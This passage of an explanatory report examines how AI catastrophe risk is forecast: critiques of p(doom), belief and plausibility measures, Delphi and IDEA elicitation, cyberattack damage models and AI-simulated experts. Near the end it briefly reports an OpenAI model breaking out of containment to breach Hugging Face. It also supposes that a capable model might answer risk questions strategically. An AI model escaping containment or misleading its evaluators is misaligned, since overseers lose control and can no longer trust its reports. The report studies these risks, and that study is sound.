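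Such a test would not make estimates of extinction from AI reliable. It would show that a forecaster exaggerates the probability of the rare events in the test, such as coups or dam failures, but an official would still have to assume that the forecaster does the same with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this problem with aliens. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, that record would give us no reason to believe it. This objection is the real obstacle to trusting a track record, not the enormous numbers in the thought experiment.

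Forecasts of smaller AI disasters might narrow the gap. Harford thinks we might well learn something about larger risks from the losses predicted by Tetlock's new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. A forecaster who is good at predicting AI accidents that kill a thousand people has shown a more relevant skill than one who is good at predicting elections. But the largest disasters could have different causes, so a good record of predicting accidents and cyberattacks might not show that a forecaster can predict whether an AI system will deliberately escape human control.

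### The duty to justify a restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor's remaining premise is political. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, a rule against releasing AI models openly would certainly burden the people and companies that benefit from open models, to protect against a danger that many of them don't believe in. If the government justifies a restriction with a probability, the forecaster has to be able to explain where the probability came from.

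Cost-benefit analysis makes the problem more serious, because even small probabilities can justify drastic measures when billions of lives are at stake. By the method behind Gowers' figure of eight million lives, a policy that removes a tenth of the risk saves about eight million lives on average if the risk is 1%, and about 80,000 if it is 0.01%. Officials cannot determine from today's evidence which of these risks is closer to the truth, yet the two might justify very different policies. For people who also count everyone who might ever be born, almost any probability is enough to justify drastic measures, and Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager.

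*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, restated the argument that these probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy and extended it to the effects of policy. A government that restricts powerful AI to a few companies might prevent a disaster, or it might make one more likely by leaving everyone dependent on the same few models. A cost-benefit analysis would then leave it uncertain whether the policy helps at all. The paper also reports that many scholars who opposed California's SB 1047 seemed to think the government was exceeding its legitimate authority, because its reasons did not convince people who didn't already share the bill's assumptions.

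They prefer measures that would be useful however dangerous AI turns out to be, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also want governments to reduce the uncertainty by funding research on risks and collecting reports of failures.

By November 2026 their tone had changed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation and called advanced AI a transformative technology whose abilities they expect to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research and plan to test for it regularly, though in their first results expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents had written. They still want a broad set of defences and call resilience the most neglected of them. They summarise their worldview in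 four theses, none of which includes a probability of catastrophe. This is consistent with the 2024 argument, which did not depend on AI being weak.

It is reasonable to expect governments to justify restrictions, but they have other duties too. People who could die in an AI disaster can also reasonably reject the belief that the risk is small enough to ignore. A treaty that bans large training runs needs a much stronger justification than a requirement to report safety tests. In their 2025 paper, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe better transparency as helpful whatever the risk.

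### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that unreliable estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are too high rather than too low. They give several reasons, which vary in strength.

One possible source of bias in these estimates is who becomes a forecaster. People often go into AI research because they believe the technology can change the world, and that belief gives them good reason to think the change could be terrible. The forecasting community also overlaps with effective altruism, where worry about AI is common. This explanation fits the 2022 tournament's experts better than its superforecasters, far fewer of whom had attended an effective altruism meetup. It doesn't easily explain AI Impacts' survey, in which even researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave a median estimate of 5%.

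Narayanan and Kapoor also write that a high p(doom) seems to have become a way for people in AI safety to show their commitment to the cause. That is plausible for estimates given in public, where friends and colleagues will see them, but less so for anonymous surveys. A researcher could measure the effect by asking the same people for estimates both privately and under their own names, but Narayanan and Kapoor offer no such evidence. Groups that consider AI overhyped could reward low estimates in the same way.

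Their more technical argument concerns scoring penalties. A forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score if it happens, and no later success can bring the average back to a finite value. They conclude that a forecaster unsure between a low and a high number should choose one near the top of the range.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The median is 0.1%, but the forecaster gets the best expected score by announcing the mean, which is 2.2%. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that these scores reward the mean, and suggest that the median may be closer to what we ordinarily mean by a person's belief. But 2.2% is the right number for calculating an expected loss and the fair price for a bet, so it is not an exaggeration. The Brier score also rewards the mean, and it has no infinite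 penalty. In any case, nobody had scored the best-known estimates of extinction against an outcome, so fear of a bad score is unlikely to have raised them much.

Their last reason is that published medians may now act as anchors, particularly in any future tournament that pays people for predicting one another's answers. Anchoring would make later estimates agree more than the evidence justifies, but not necessarily make them higher, since a forecaster who starts from the superforecasters' 0.38% would be anchored low.

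### Or too low?

Narayanan and Kapoor say in another footnote that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk. They find those reasons less persuasive and don't list them, because they consider them outside the scope of their argument. Campaigners use high estimates to justify rules that restrict freedom, they argue, so the high estimates are the ones that need defending. They write that possible underestimation would deserve the same scrutiny if people started to demand restrictions because the risk was low.

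Estimates of AI catastrophe could be too low for several reasons. Superforecasters and experts have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, so they may have allowed for too few years of danger. Splitting an argument into stages, as Carlsmith did, can also lower the final probability. Employees of AI companies may find it uncomfortable to conclude that the technology could kill everyone, because their salaries and shares depend on its success. A professor with no such interest may still give a low number to avoid looking foolish.

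Narayanan and Kapoor advised anyone who insisted on using the tournament's estimates to prefer the superforecasters', because past research had found that generalists trained in forecasting beat subject experts. But in the tournament's early results, the experts did about as well overall and better on AI progress, which removes much of the reason to prefer the superforecasters' lower estimate.

Examining only overestimation makes sense for deciding who has to justify a law. A legislature can reject a ban because its supporters' estimate is poor without learning that the risk is low, just as a court can acquit someone because the prosecution's evidence is weak without finding that the person is innocent. An official who wants to know how large the risk is has to consider underestimation too, and nobody has measured either error well enough to say which is larger.

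### Replies in defence of probabilities

A product manager at Metaculus, who had previously worked at the Forecasting Research Institute, soon published a defence of probabilities. Its first argument is that words are vague. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", but one reader may take "negligible" to mean one in a thousand and another may take it to mean one in a billion.

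The manager imagines an optimist who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and a pessimist who puts it at 10%. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The optimist, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The pessimist, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%. The two had disagreed about the near future as well as about the catastrophe.

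The example contains a mistake that strengthens its point. If the attack has a 1% chance and would raise the risk to one in a thousand, then the attack alone contributes 1% × 0.1%, or one in 100,000, to the total. That is ten times the optimist's original estimate of one in a million. Simple arithmetic reveals the contradiction, which would have been invisible if the optimist had gone from "extremely unlikely" to "very unlikely". However, consistent numbers can still be badly wrong, so this defence doesn't answer the objection that the estimates lack a reference class and a theory.

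The manager addresses the missing reference class more directly with the example of nuclear war. The nuclear policy expert James Acton compared forecasting the use of nuclear weapons to predicting an American presidential election using only the results from before 1804. He still thought it worth trying, partly because forecasters have to ask which events would make escalation more likely. On Metaculus, the combined forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Over the same weeks, some published articles were still predicting no invasion.

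This is a good case for forecasting unusual events, but it differs from AI extinction in the most important ways. There had been many earlier invasions, new evidence about Russian troops arrived almost daily, and everyone knew the answer within months. The manager also suggests trusting people who have been right about AI's progress. That partly answers the claim that nobody can show relevant skill, but short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to estimates of long-term risk, so officials would still face a wide range of numbers.

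The two sides are closer on one point than they appear. The manager thinks the exact distribution of p(doom) estimates matters less to policymakers than the early signs of a disaster and the level of risk they are willing to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI's test performance and economic effects.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied more simply that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can know that it is low. Another reader compared the situation to giant aliens landing on Earth. We would have no data for calculating the danger, but we would expect the government to keep them away from people until it knew more. Both replies accept what Narayanan and Kapoor say about reference classes, theories and track records, but dispute that their conclusion about policy follows from it.

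The objection is fair, because Narayanan and Kapoor do more than say that the risk is unknown. They also write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. "Likely" is a probability judgment about the same unprecedented future. They also say that Lina Khan's 15% estimate was about a thousand times too high to be called techno-optimism, which suggests they would put the limit for an optimist near 0.015%.

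Defenders of probabilities also argue that any policy implies some judgment of likelihood. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a government can choose measures that would help in every case without knowing the risk. That is a good answer for early warning systems and whistleblower protection, which cost little and have few opponents among people worried about AI.

Choosing policies that work across different futures isn't possible when a measure helps in one future and harms in another. "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, acknowledges that such measures exist. Open release of models, they write, would spread the means of defence if AI remains an ordinary technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend cautiously pursuing such measures for now and being ready to change course.

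As an invented example, suppose that open release does one unit of good if AI remains ordinary and 1,000 units of harm if it doesn't. Releasing models is then worthwhile on average only if the chance of the bad case is below about 0.1%. Someone who recommends release need not have an exact number in mind, but must think that the bad case is unlikely enough, or the harm small enough, for the benefits to outweigh the risk. Leaving out the number makes that judgment harder for critics to check.

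Another reader raised a problem for both sides. To know how much a policy would change the risk, a policymaker needs a clear idea of what would happen without it. For an asteroid, that means calculating the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies already work to make their systems controllable as part of making a product that people will buy. Two forecasters could agree about the technology and still give different risks because they assume different amounts of safety work. A better track record or reference class would not fix this, but a forecaster could reduce the problem by stating which precautions the estimate assumes.

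### Belief and plausibility

Lohn, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), agrees that ignorance is the main problem. In May 2026 he proposed reporting other numbers alongside the probability instead of abandoning numbers. One, belief, measures the strength of the evidence for an event. Another, plausibility, is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

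In Lohn's die example, one face is a star, two are blank, and three are unseen. Belief in a star is 1/6 and plausibility is 4/6, with the probability estimate of 1/3 between them. If someone turned over the unseen faces, belief and plausibility would converge on the true probability.

C stands for certainty that the catastrophe will happen, N for certainty that it won't, and I for ignorance. Belief is C, and plausibility is C + I. An expert who says "25%" could mean any of the following.

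| C, N, I | Belief | Plausibility | What the expert would be saying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 25% | 25% | The odds are known, and they are one in four |
| 0.001, 0.003, 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | There is hardly any evidence, and what there is mostly points against catastrophe |
| 0.25, 0, 0.75 | 25% | 100% | There is some evidence for catastrophe and none against it |

A government might respond to the expert in the first row by preparing for a known danger, and to the expert in the second row by paying for research. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that it won't.

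The extra questions could also show what a disagreement is about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 follow-up, sceptics began with an estimate of 0.1% and concerned participants with 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have held the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptics were 50% ignorant and the concerned group 99.8% ignorant. They would then have differed only over the evidence against catastrophe and how much they didn't know. Their written arguments suggest otherwise, because the concerned group cited evidence for catastrophe, such as the extinction of less intelligent species, but nobody had asked the questions that would settle it.

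The method also has weaknesses. Its conversion back to a probability, C/(C + N), ignores the unknown part. In the last row of the table, this gives 100%, because an expert has a little evidence for catastrophe and none against. Splitting the unknown part evenly would instead give 62.5% for that row and about 50% for the row above it. The method therefore shows how much of a probability comes from a convention for dealing with ignorance, but it doesn't identify the right convention.

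Combining experts' estimates is harder. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe and combines their views in several ways. The results depend on what the experts mean by the remaining 85% and 80%, and on how the analyst handles conflict between them. Yager's rule counts conflict as ignorance, while Dempster's rule discards it and scales up what is left.

| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Way of combining | Belief | Plausibility |
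|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either rule | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The same, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager's rule | 7.6% | 59% |
| The same, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster's rule | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

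Belief varies about tenfold and plausibility by a factor of 24, depending on which of the three rules is used to combine the same expert estimates. Logarithmic pooling, a kind of weighted geometric average, is meant for experts who are interpreting the same evidence. The other two rules assume that each expert brings independent evidence, but AI experts have mostly read the same arguments.

Combining several experts' estimates can produce absurd results, depending on how the rest of each expert's belief is treated. Suppose ten experts each give a 15% chance of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% is treated as ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a combined belief in catastrophe of 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%. If it is treated as belief that there will be no catastrophe, the same rule gives about one in 34 million. A client could therefore get a frightening or reassuring number from the same ten interviews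 by choosing the assumption that produces it.

Lohn admits that the rules can produce paradoxes. In a well-known kind of example, one investigator is 99% sure that sabotage caused an accident, another is 99% sure that human error did, and each gives a software fault 1%. Dempster's rule discards every combination on which they disagree, so it assigns complete certainty to the software fault.

He also concedes that belief and plausibility are attempts to quantify something unknowable, and that analysts have had less practice with them than with probabilities. A government can't work out from them how much to spend. For the expert with 0.1% belief and 99.7% plausibility, treating the two as lower and upper limits on the probability would put the expected cost of a $100 trillion disaster between $100 billion and $99.7 trillion.

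Lohn expects that when experts know very little, their plausibility figures may be alarmingly high and lead to more aggressive policy. Headline writers would probably prefer "99.7% plausible" even to "25%", and few readers would understand that the higher figure mostly measured how little the expert knew. Officials can avoid much of this by asking Lohn's two extra questions and reading each expert's answers separately instead of combining them into a single figure.

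## Does structured elicitation produce better estimates?

When an official collects estimates from several experts, the result depends on the wording of the question, whether the experts hear one another's answers, and the method used to combine those answers. Researchers in defence, ecology and engineering have worked on these problems since the 1950s. Their best-known methods are Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model, and teams studying AI risk now use Delphi and IDEA.

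### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's model

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions separately and write down their reasons. The organisers remove the names, send everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and ask the questions again. After a few rounds, they report the final answers, often as a median and a range. Because the participants don't know who wrote what, a famous professor's answer should count for no more than anyone else's.

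Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer used an early version of the Delphi method at RAND, then an American defence research institute, to ask seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and the last from 167 to 360. Nobody ever learned the right number, so the experiment couldn't show whether the estimates had become more accurate as they converged.

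Later experiments used questions with known answers. A 1999 review of these experiments by Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Delphi groups were also usually more accurate than ordinary discussion groups. But many participants were students answering general knowledge questions, so specialists predicting the effects of a new technology might not benefit as much.

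IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first researches the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. The experts then discuss their answers with a facilitator and make a second private estimate. Analysts average the second estimates, and the experts don't have to reach a consensus.

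Before averaging, the analysts usually adjust the ranges to the same level of confidence. If an expert gives a best guess of 20 and is 50% confident in a range of 10 to 30, the analysts can convert this to an 80% range by multiplying the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/50, which gives 4 to 36. In a test published in 2018, 76 people used IDEA to forecast conditions on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. Discussion generally improved their estimates, and the group averages did better than most individuals' estimates.

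The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the Netherlands, gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. Besides the questions of interest, each expert answers about ten questions whose answers the analyst knows. For each of these, the expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answer should fall below the lowest value about 5% of the time, between the lowest and middle values about 45% of the time, and so on.

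The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly as this expert by chance. The information score is higher when the expert gives narrower ranges. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and the analyst can exclude anyone whose calibration is too poor. In this invented example, three experts estimate the chance that a cyberattack will succeed.

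| Expert | True answers in each of the four intervals, lowest to highest | Calibration | Information | Weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 59% | 10% |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 41% | 20% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0% | 60% |

Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true answers fell outside them, so the analyst excludes C. The products for A and B are 0.68 and about 0.47, which give them weights of 59% and 41%. The combined estimate is 0.59 × 10% + 0.41 × 20%, or about 14%. A plain average of all three experts' estimates would be 30%.

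Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, objected that early evaluations of Cooke's model tested the weights on the same questions used to set them. Cooke and Abigail Colson later examined 33 professional studies, using some test questions to set the weights and others to check them. The weighted combinations usually beat plain averages. Suitable test questions are hard to find for AI risk. An analyst could ask about last year's ransomware payments, but an expert who knows the answer may be no better at predicting what criminals will do with an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

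### Which rules require numbers?

Regulation has created some of the demand for better methods. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain that the Code asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods to model and estimate systemic risks, but doesn't define those methods. There is no agreement yet on which methods qualify.

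The Code calls for estimates of the probability and severity of harm, but companies can give them in words or scores, such as "moderate" risk. Companies' own safety frameworks mostly set capability limits beyond which the company must add safeguards. Like compute thresholds, these limits are a substitute for a limit on risk itself. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) objects that a dangerous capability is only a source of risk, and that the harm also depends on who uses it and against whom.

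| Source of demand | What a company has to assess | Must it state a probability of harm? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Probability and severity of systemic risks | No, it can use words or scores |
| Company safety frameworks | Whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability | Generally no |
| Proposed risk limits | Whether the probability or expected amount of harm is below a set figure | Yes |

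Supporters of numerical limits often point to aviation. American regulators require that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues want AI developers to be able to make similar claims, such as being 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year if a model scores above a certain level on a test. Jackson and colleagues describe another proposal, in which a calculated probability would trigger a pause in deployment or a compulsory audit.

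The Code has also influenced which risks researchers try to estimate. Murray and colleagues want their method to cover the four risks the Code lists as systemic: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They don't claim it works for more gradual harms, such as disruption of the labour market. A risk that regulators leave off the list may get fewer estimates, even if it is larger than the risks on it.

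### Nine models of cyberattacks

In December 2025, a team led by the French nonprofit SaferAI published a detailed attempt to put the method into practice. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack. For each, they calculated

yearly damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack.

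Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The yearly damage is $50 million. If AI raised each of these four numbers by a modest 20%, the damage would roughly double, to $104 million.

The team split the chance of success into stages such as entering a network, moving between its computers and stealing data. It took the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics. In the models, an attack succeeds only if every included stage does, so the team multiplied the probabilities, each conditional on success at the previous stage. If each of five stages has an 80% chance of success, the attack succeeds 33% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 90%, the attack succeeds 59% of the time.

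The team connected these numbers to AI using two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses 40 real software vulnerabilities. The experts estimated each factor assuming that attackers had an AI system able to solve a particular task and all easier ones. A developer could then test a new model and use the results to find the estimated damage without consulting the experts again.

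Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached agreed to take part. They used a version of IDEA to make estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, a full set was 50 estimates per expert in each round. Each estimate included a best guess, a range and a level of confidence. Superforecasters ran an online discussion between the two rounds.

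Repeating this for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so the team used simulated experts for the other eight. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists and asked it to answer as each of them. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values. The table shows how the models' estimated damage changed when attackers had the best AI of autumn 2025 instead of little or no AI help.

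| Attack | Attacker's skill, from 1 to 5 | Estimated damage with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 1 | Largest proportional rise |
| Data theft using bought passwords | 2 | Rise |
| Stealing network access to sell | 2 | Rise |
| Flooding a service with traffic | 3 | Rise |
| Ransomware against a small company | 3 | Rise |
| Ransomware against a large company | 3 | Fall |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure | 4 | Rise |
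| Sabotage of large infrastructure | 4 | Rise |
| State espionage | 5 | Fall |

The estimates were significantly higher for AI able to solve every task in both benchmarks. In the models, AI did not consistently help beginners more than skilled attackers. The team had included only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so a rise in seven of the nine is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general.

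The two falls may partly result from how the simulated experts stated their uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of attacks, the team calculated the average with a formula close to (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest)/6. Suppose the estimate without AI is 1 to 30 attacks a year by each group, with a best guess of 2, which gives an average of 6.5. A simulated expert then estimates 2 to 4 attacks with AI, with a best guess of 3, which gives an average of 3. The average falls by more than half, even though the best guess rises by half, because the new range leaves out the very active groups.

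The small-company scenario allowed a comparison between human experts and experts simulated by a chatbot. The simulated experts' probabilities of success were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because these gaps multiply, the humans' estimates of the increase in total damage were sometimes more than ten times as large. The choice between human and simulated experts could therefore determine whether a model appeared to meet a limit on expected damage.

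The nine people were a convenience sample, and they may differ from the 34 who didn't take part. Some of their answers also looked careless. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of their estimate without it, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. With so few people, one mistaken answer can noticeably change the average. Errors also compound across the factors. If experts put all ten factors 20% too high, the final estimate will be about six times the correct value.

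The step from a benchmark score to harm is probably the weakest. There are no data on how much more often attackers break into computer networks once they have an AI system that can solve a particular benchmark task, so the experts had to guess. The benchmarks don't test social engineering (tricking people), yet the largest estimated rise was for phishing, which depends on it. The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders don't improve their defences in response.

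Murray and colleagues warn against using their exact numbers for decisions. They hope publishing the numbers will let experts see precisely where they disagree, and the models do make that easier. A critic who thinks the damage estimate is too high can say whether it assumes too many attackers or too high a success rate for break-ins. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities. The difference may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, but it still suggests that better counts of attackers and attacks would be worth funding.

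### A Delphi study with 272 experts

The 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities that Scribner charted comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks, conducted in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would take no further precautions against AI risks, and once assuming they would take "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones.

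Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. These are the average estimates for some of the risks.

| Risk | No new precautions | Pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
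| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 without new precautions. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these estimates, because the risks overlap and the experts didn't estimate the combined probability. An AI-designed biological weapon, for instance, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Treating the 18 risks as independent would give at least an 85% chance (1 − 0.9^18) of at least one catastrophe.

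The definition of catastrophe explains much of the difference between these estimates and those from other surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires about 800 times as many deaths, and a financial loss alone doesn't qualify. The study's team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when a pilot test showed that some risks already caused that much damage every year. This left a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", so the experts had to decide for themselves which level applied to a loss of $50 billion.

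Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. This kept out uninformed answers, but it also left the estimates to people who may have chosen their subject because it worried them. The team invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them took part. The other 109 participants presumably came through a public form or professional networks. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the data collection, analysis or reporting.

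The repeated rounds should have let experts learn from one another. After the first round, they could see charts of the group's answers, other experts' comments and AI-written summaries of those comments. But the paper doesn't report how far the estimates moved, so readers can't tell whether the rounds made much difference. The data are public, so other researchers may be able to work this out. They would have to allow for the 58 experts who did not complete all three rounds, because an average can change when people leave even if nobody changes their mind.

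Even a large movement towards the middle would be ambiguous, because experts could be responding to a good argument or merely to the discomfort of being at the edge of a chart. To separate learning from conformity, a team could show half the experts only the chart and the other half only the written reasons. If the chart moved people as far as the reasons did, conformity would be the more likely explanation. The team could also add questions that will have answers within months and check whether the experts' revisions made their estimates more accurate.

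There is little sign of forced agreement on the probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues defined consensus only for other questions, such as who is vulnerable to each risk, and report that experts still differed sharply over the probability of catastrophic harm. They also write that the estimates are broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but for an estimate of 20% this allows anything from 2% upwards.

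The paper treats 10% as a convenient reference level and notes that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it. The project's website gives that level more weight. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* opens its list of findings with the 18 risks above 10%, and adds that most risk frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years "intolerable". The paper cites American dam safety guidelines for a similar claim, but they are a poor match because a financial loss can meet the paper's definition without any deaths.

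Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) then reported that experts saw a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". Its opening left out most of the detailed definition that three rounds of careful questioning had given the experts, including the $100 billion alternative.

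### Looking for better questions

Delphi and IDEA improve the answers to a question that someone has already chosen. Conditional trees can help people choose the question. Karger and colleagues had proposed them as a way to connect short-run forecasts with long-run risks. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested the idea in *Conditional Trees* (2024) on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

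Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and asked which nearer-term events would change their minds about the risk of extinction. They turned the answers into 75 questions with clear resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their forecast of extinction. The researchers ranked the questions by "value of information", which depends on how likely the event is and how much it would change the forecast.

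A simple calculation shows why an event's probability matters as well as how far it would move the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 1% chance. One event has a 50% chance of happening and would raise the estimate to 1.5% if it happened and lower it to 0.5% if it didn't, so the forecast moves by 0.5 percentage points either way. Another event would raise the estimate to 10% but has only a 1% chance of happening. If it didn't happen, the estimate would fall to about 0.91%. The average movement is only 0.18 points, so the first event is the better one to ask about.

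McCaslin and colleagues compared some of their questions with the AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative. One of the best was whether AI systems would do something such as freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. Even the top question, about AI causing large-scale deaths that met with an ineffective response, provided only 6.3% of the maximum possible value.

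The questions also differed in subject. Nearly half of the platforms' AI questions concerned the acceleration of AI and only 7% concerned concrete harms, compared with 36% and 20% in the interview-based set. This is some of the clearest evidence that popular interest leads forecasters to neglect useful questions, though the platforms weren't trying to find questions that would shed light on extinction. The evidence also depends on the judgment of eight people, and nobody will know whether they would change their minds as predicted until the events happen or fail to happen.

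The project took more than 20 interviews, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest using language models to make the process cheaper. The interviewees were either experts highly concerned about AI or relatively sceptical superforecasters. A different group might have named other events, so the method moves part of the choice of events from the researchers to the people they interview.

### Forecasts made by AI systems

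Low cost is also the main attraction of AI forecasts. A team can question a language model thousands of times and repeat the exercise whenever a new model comes out. In Tetlock's Automatic AI Risks Outlook, researchers will at least be able to score the AI forecasters' estimates of smaller losses.

Using simulated experts is harder to justify. They estimate quantities that people rarely record, such as how often an attacker fails at a particular stage, so Murray and colleagues could compare their estimates only with those of nine human experts. Agreement shows that a model can imitate human experts, but both could still be inaccurate.

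Five simulated experts also provide much less information than five independent experts, because the same model produces them all. If five estimates have independent and equally large errors, averaging them cuts the typical error by 55%. If those errors instead have a correlation of 0.9, averaging cuts it by only 4%. The simulated experts in the cyber study varied less than the human ones, and a client could easily mistake that narrow spread for confidence. An initial trial of a second round didn't significantly improve the simulated experts' estimates.

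Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity, since the estimates come from the same kind of system whose danger the client wants to assess. A more capable model might recognise the purpose of the questions and answer strategically. Jackson and colleagues also expect policymakers to trust simulated experts less than human ones, even when both forecast equally well. A regulator who has to defend a decision in court would probably rather cite nine named specialists than one model simulating five experts.

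### What a better procedure can't settle

Structure removes some common faults. A written definition of catastrophe makes it less likely that one expert will imagine a recession while another imagines extinction. Private answers make it harder for one confident speaker to lead the group, though IDEA's discussion stage brings back some of that risk. Written reasons and separate stages let outsiders identify which assumption they reject. The experiments in other fields suggest that such procedures also improve accuracy, at least slightly, on questions whose answers can be checked.

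Someone still chooses the question and the experts before the procedure starts. All nine cyber scenarios involve a human attacker who uses AI as a tool. In July 2026, Axios reported that an OpenAI model had broken out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Even careful estimates from the nine experts could not have covered that kind of attack, because nobody had asked them about it.

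Jackson and colleagues, several of whom develop these methods themselves, organised a workshop with 22 specialists to discuss what remains unsolved. One of the colleagues, Lohn, had proposed reporting belief and plausibility. Jackson and colleagues regard many existing risk models as lower limits, because any manageable set of scenarios leaves out part of the danger. The list of scenarios is incomplete even for cyberattacks, and for loss of control there are no past cases from which to make one.

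Adding factors to a risk model doesn't necessarily improve its estimate, because the factors may be related. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so treating those abilities as independent can give the wrong overall risk. A model with five factors has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten factors has 45. Estimating every relationship in the larger model would require dozens of further guesses, and the extra uncertainty could cancel out the benefit.

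The usual way to check a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened, as insurers do with floods. For AI catastrophes, this would mean waiting for enough of them to occur, which is unacceptable. Workshop participants discussed partial checks, such as changing one assumption at a time to see whether the conclusion still holds. These checks can show that a model is fragile, but a model that passes all of them can still be wrong.

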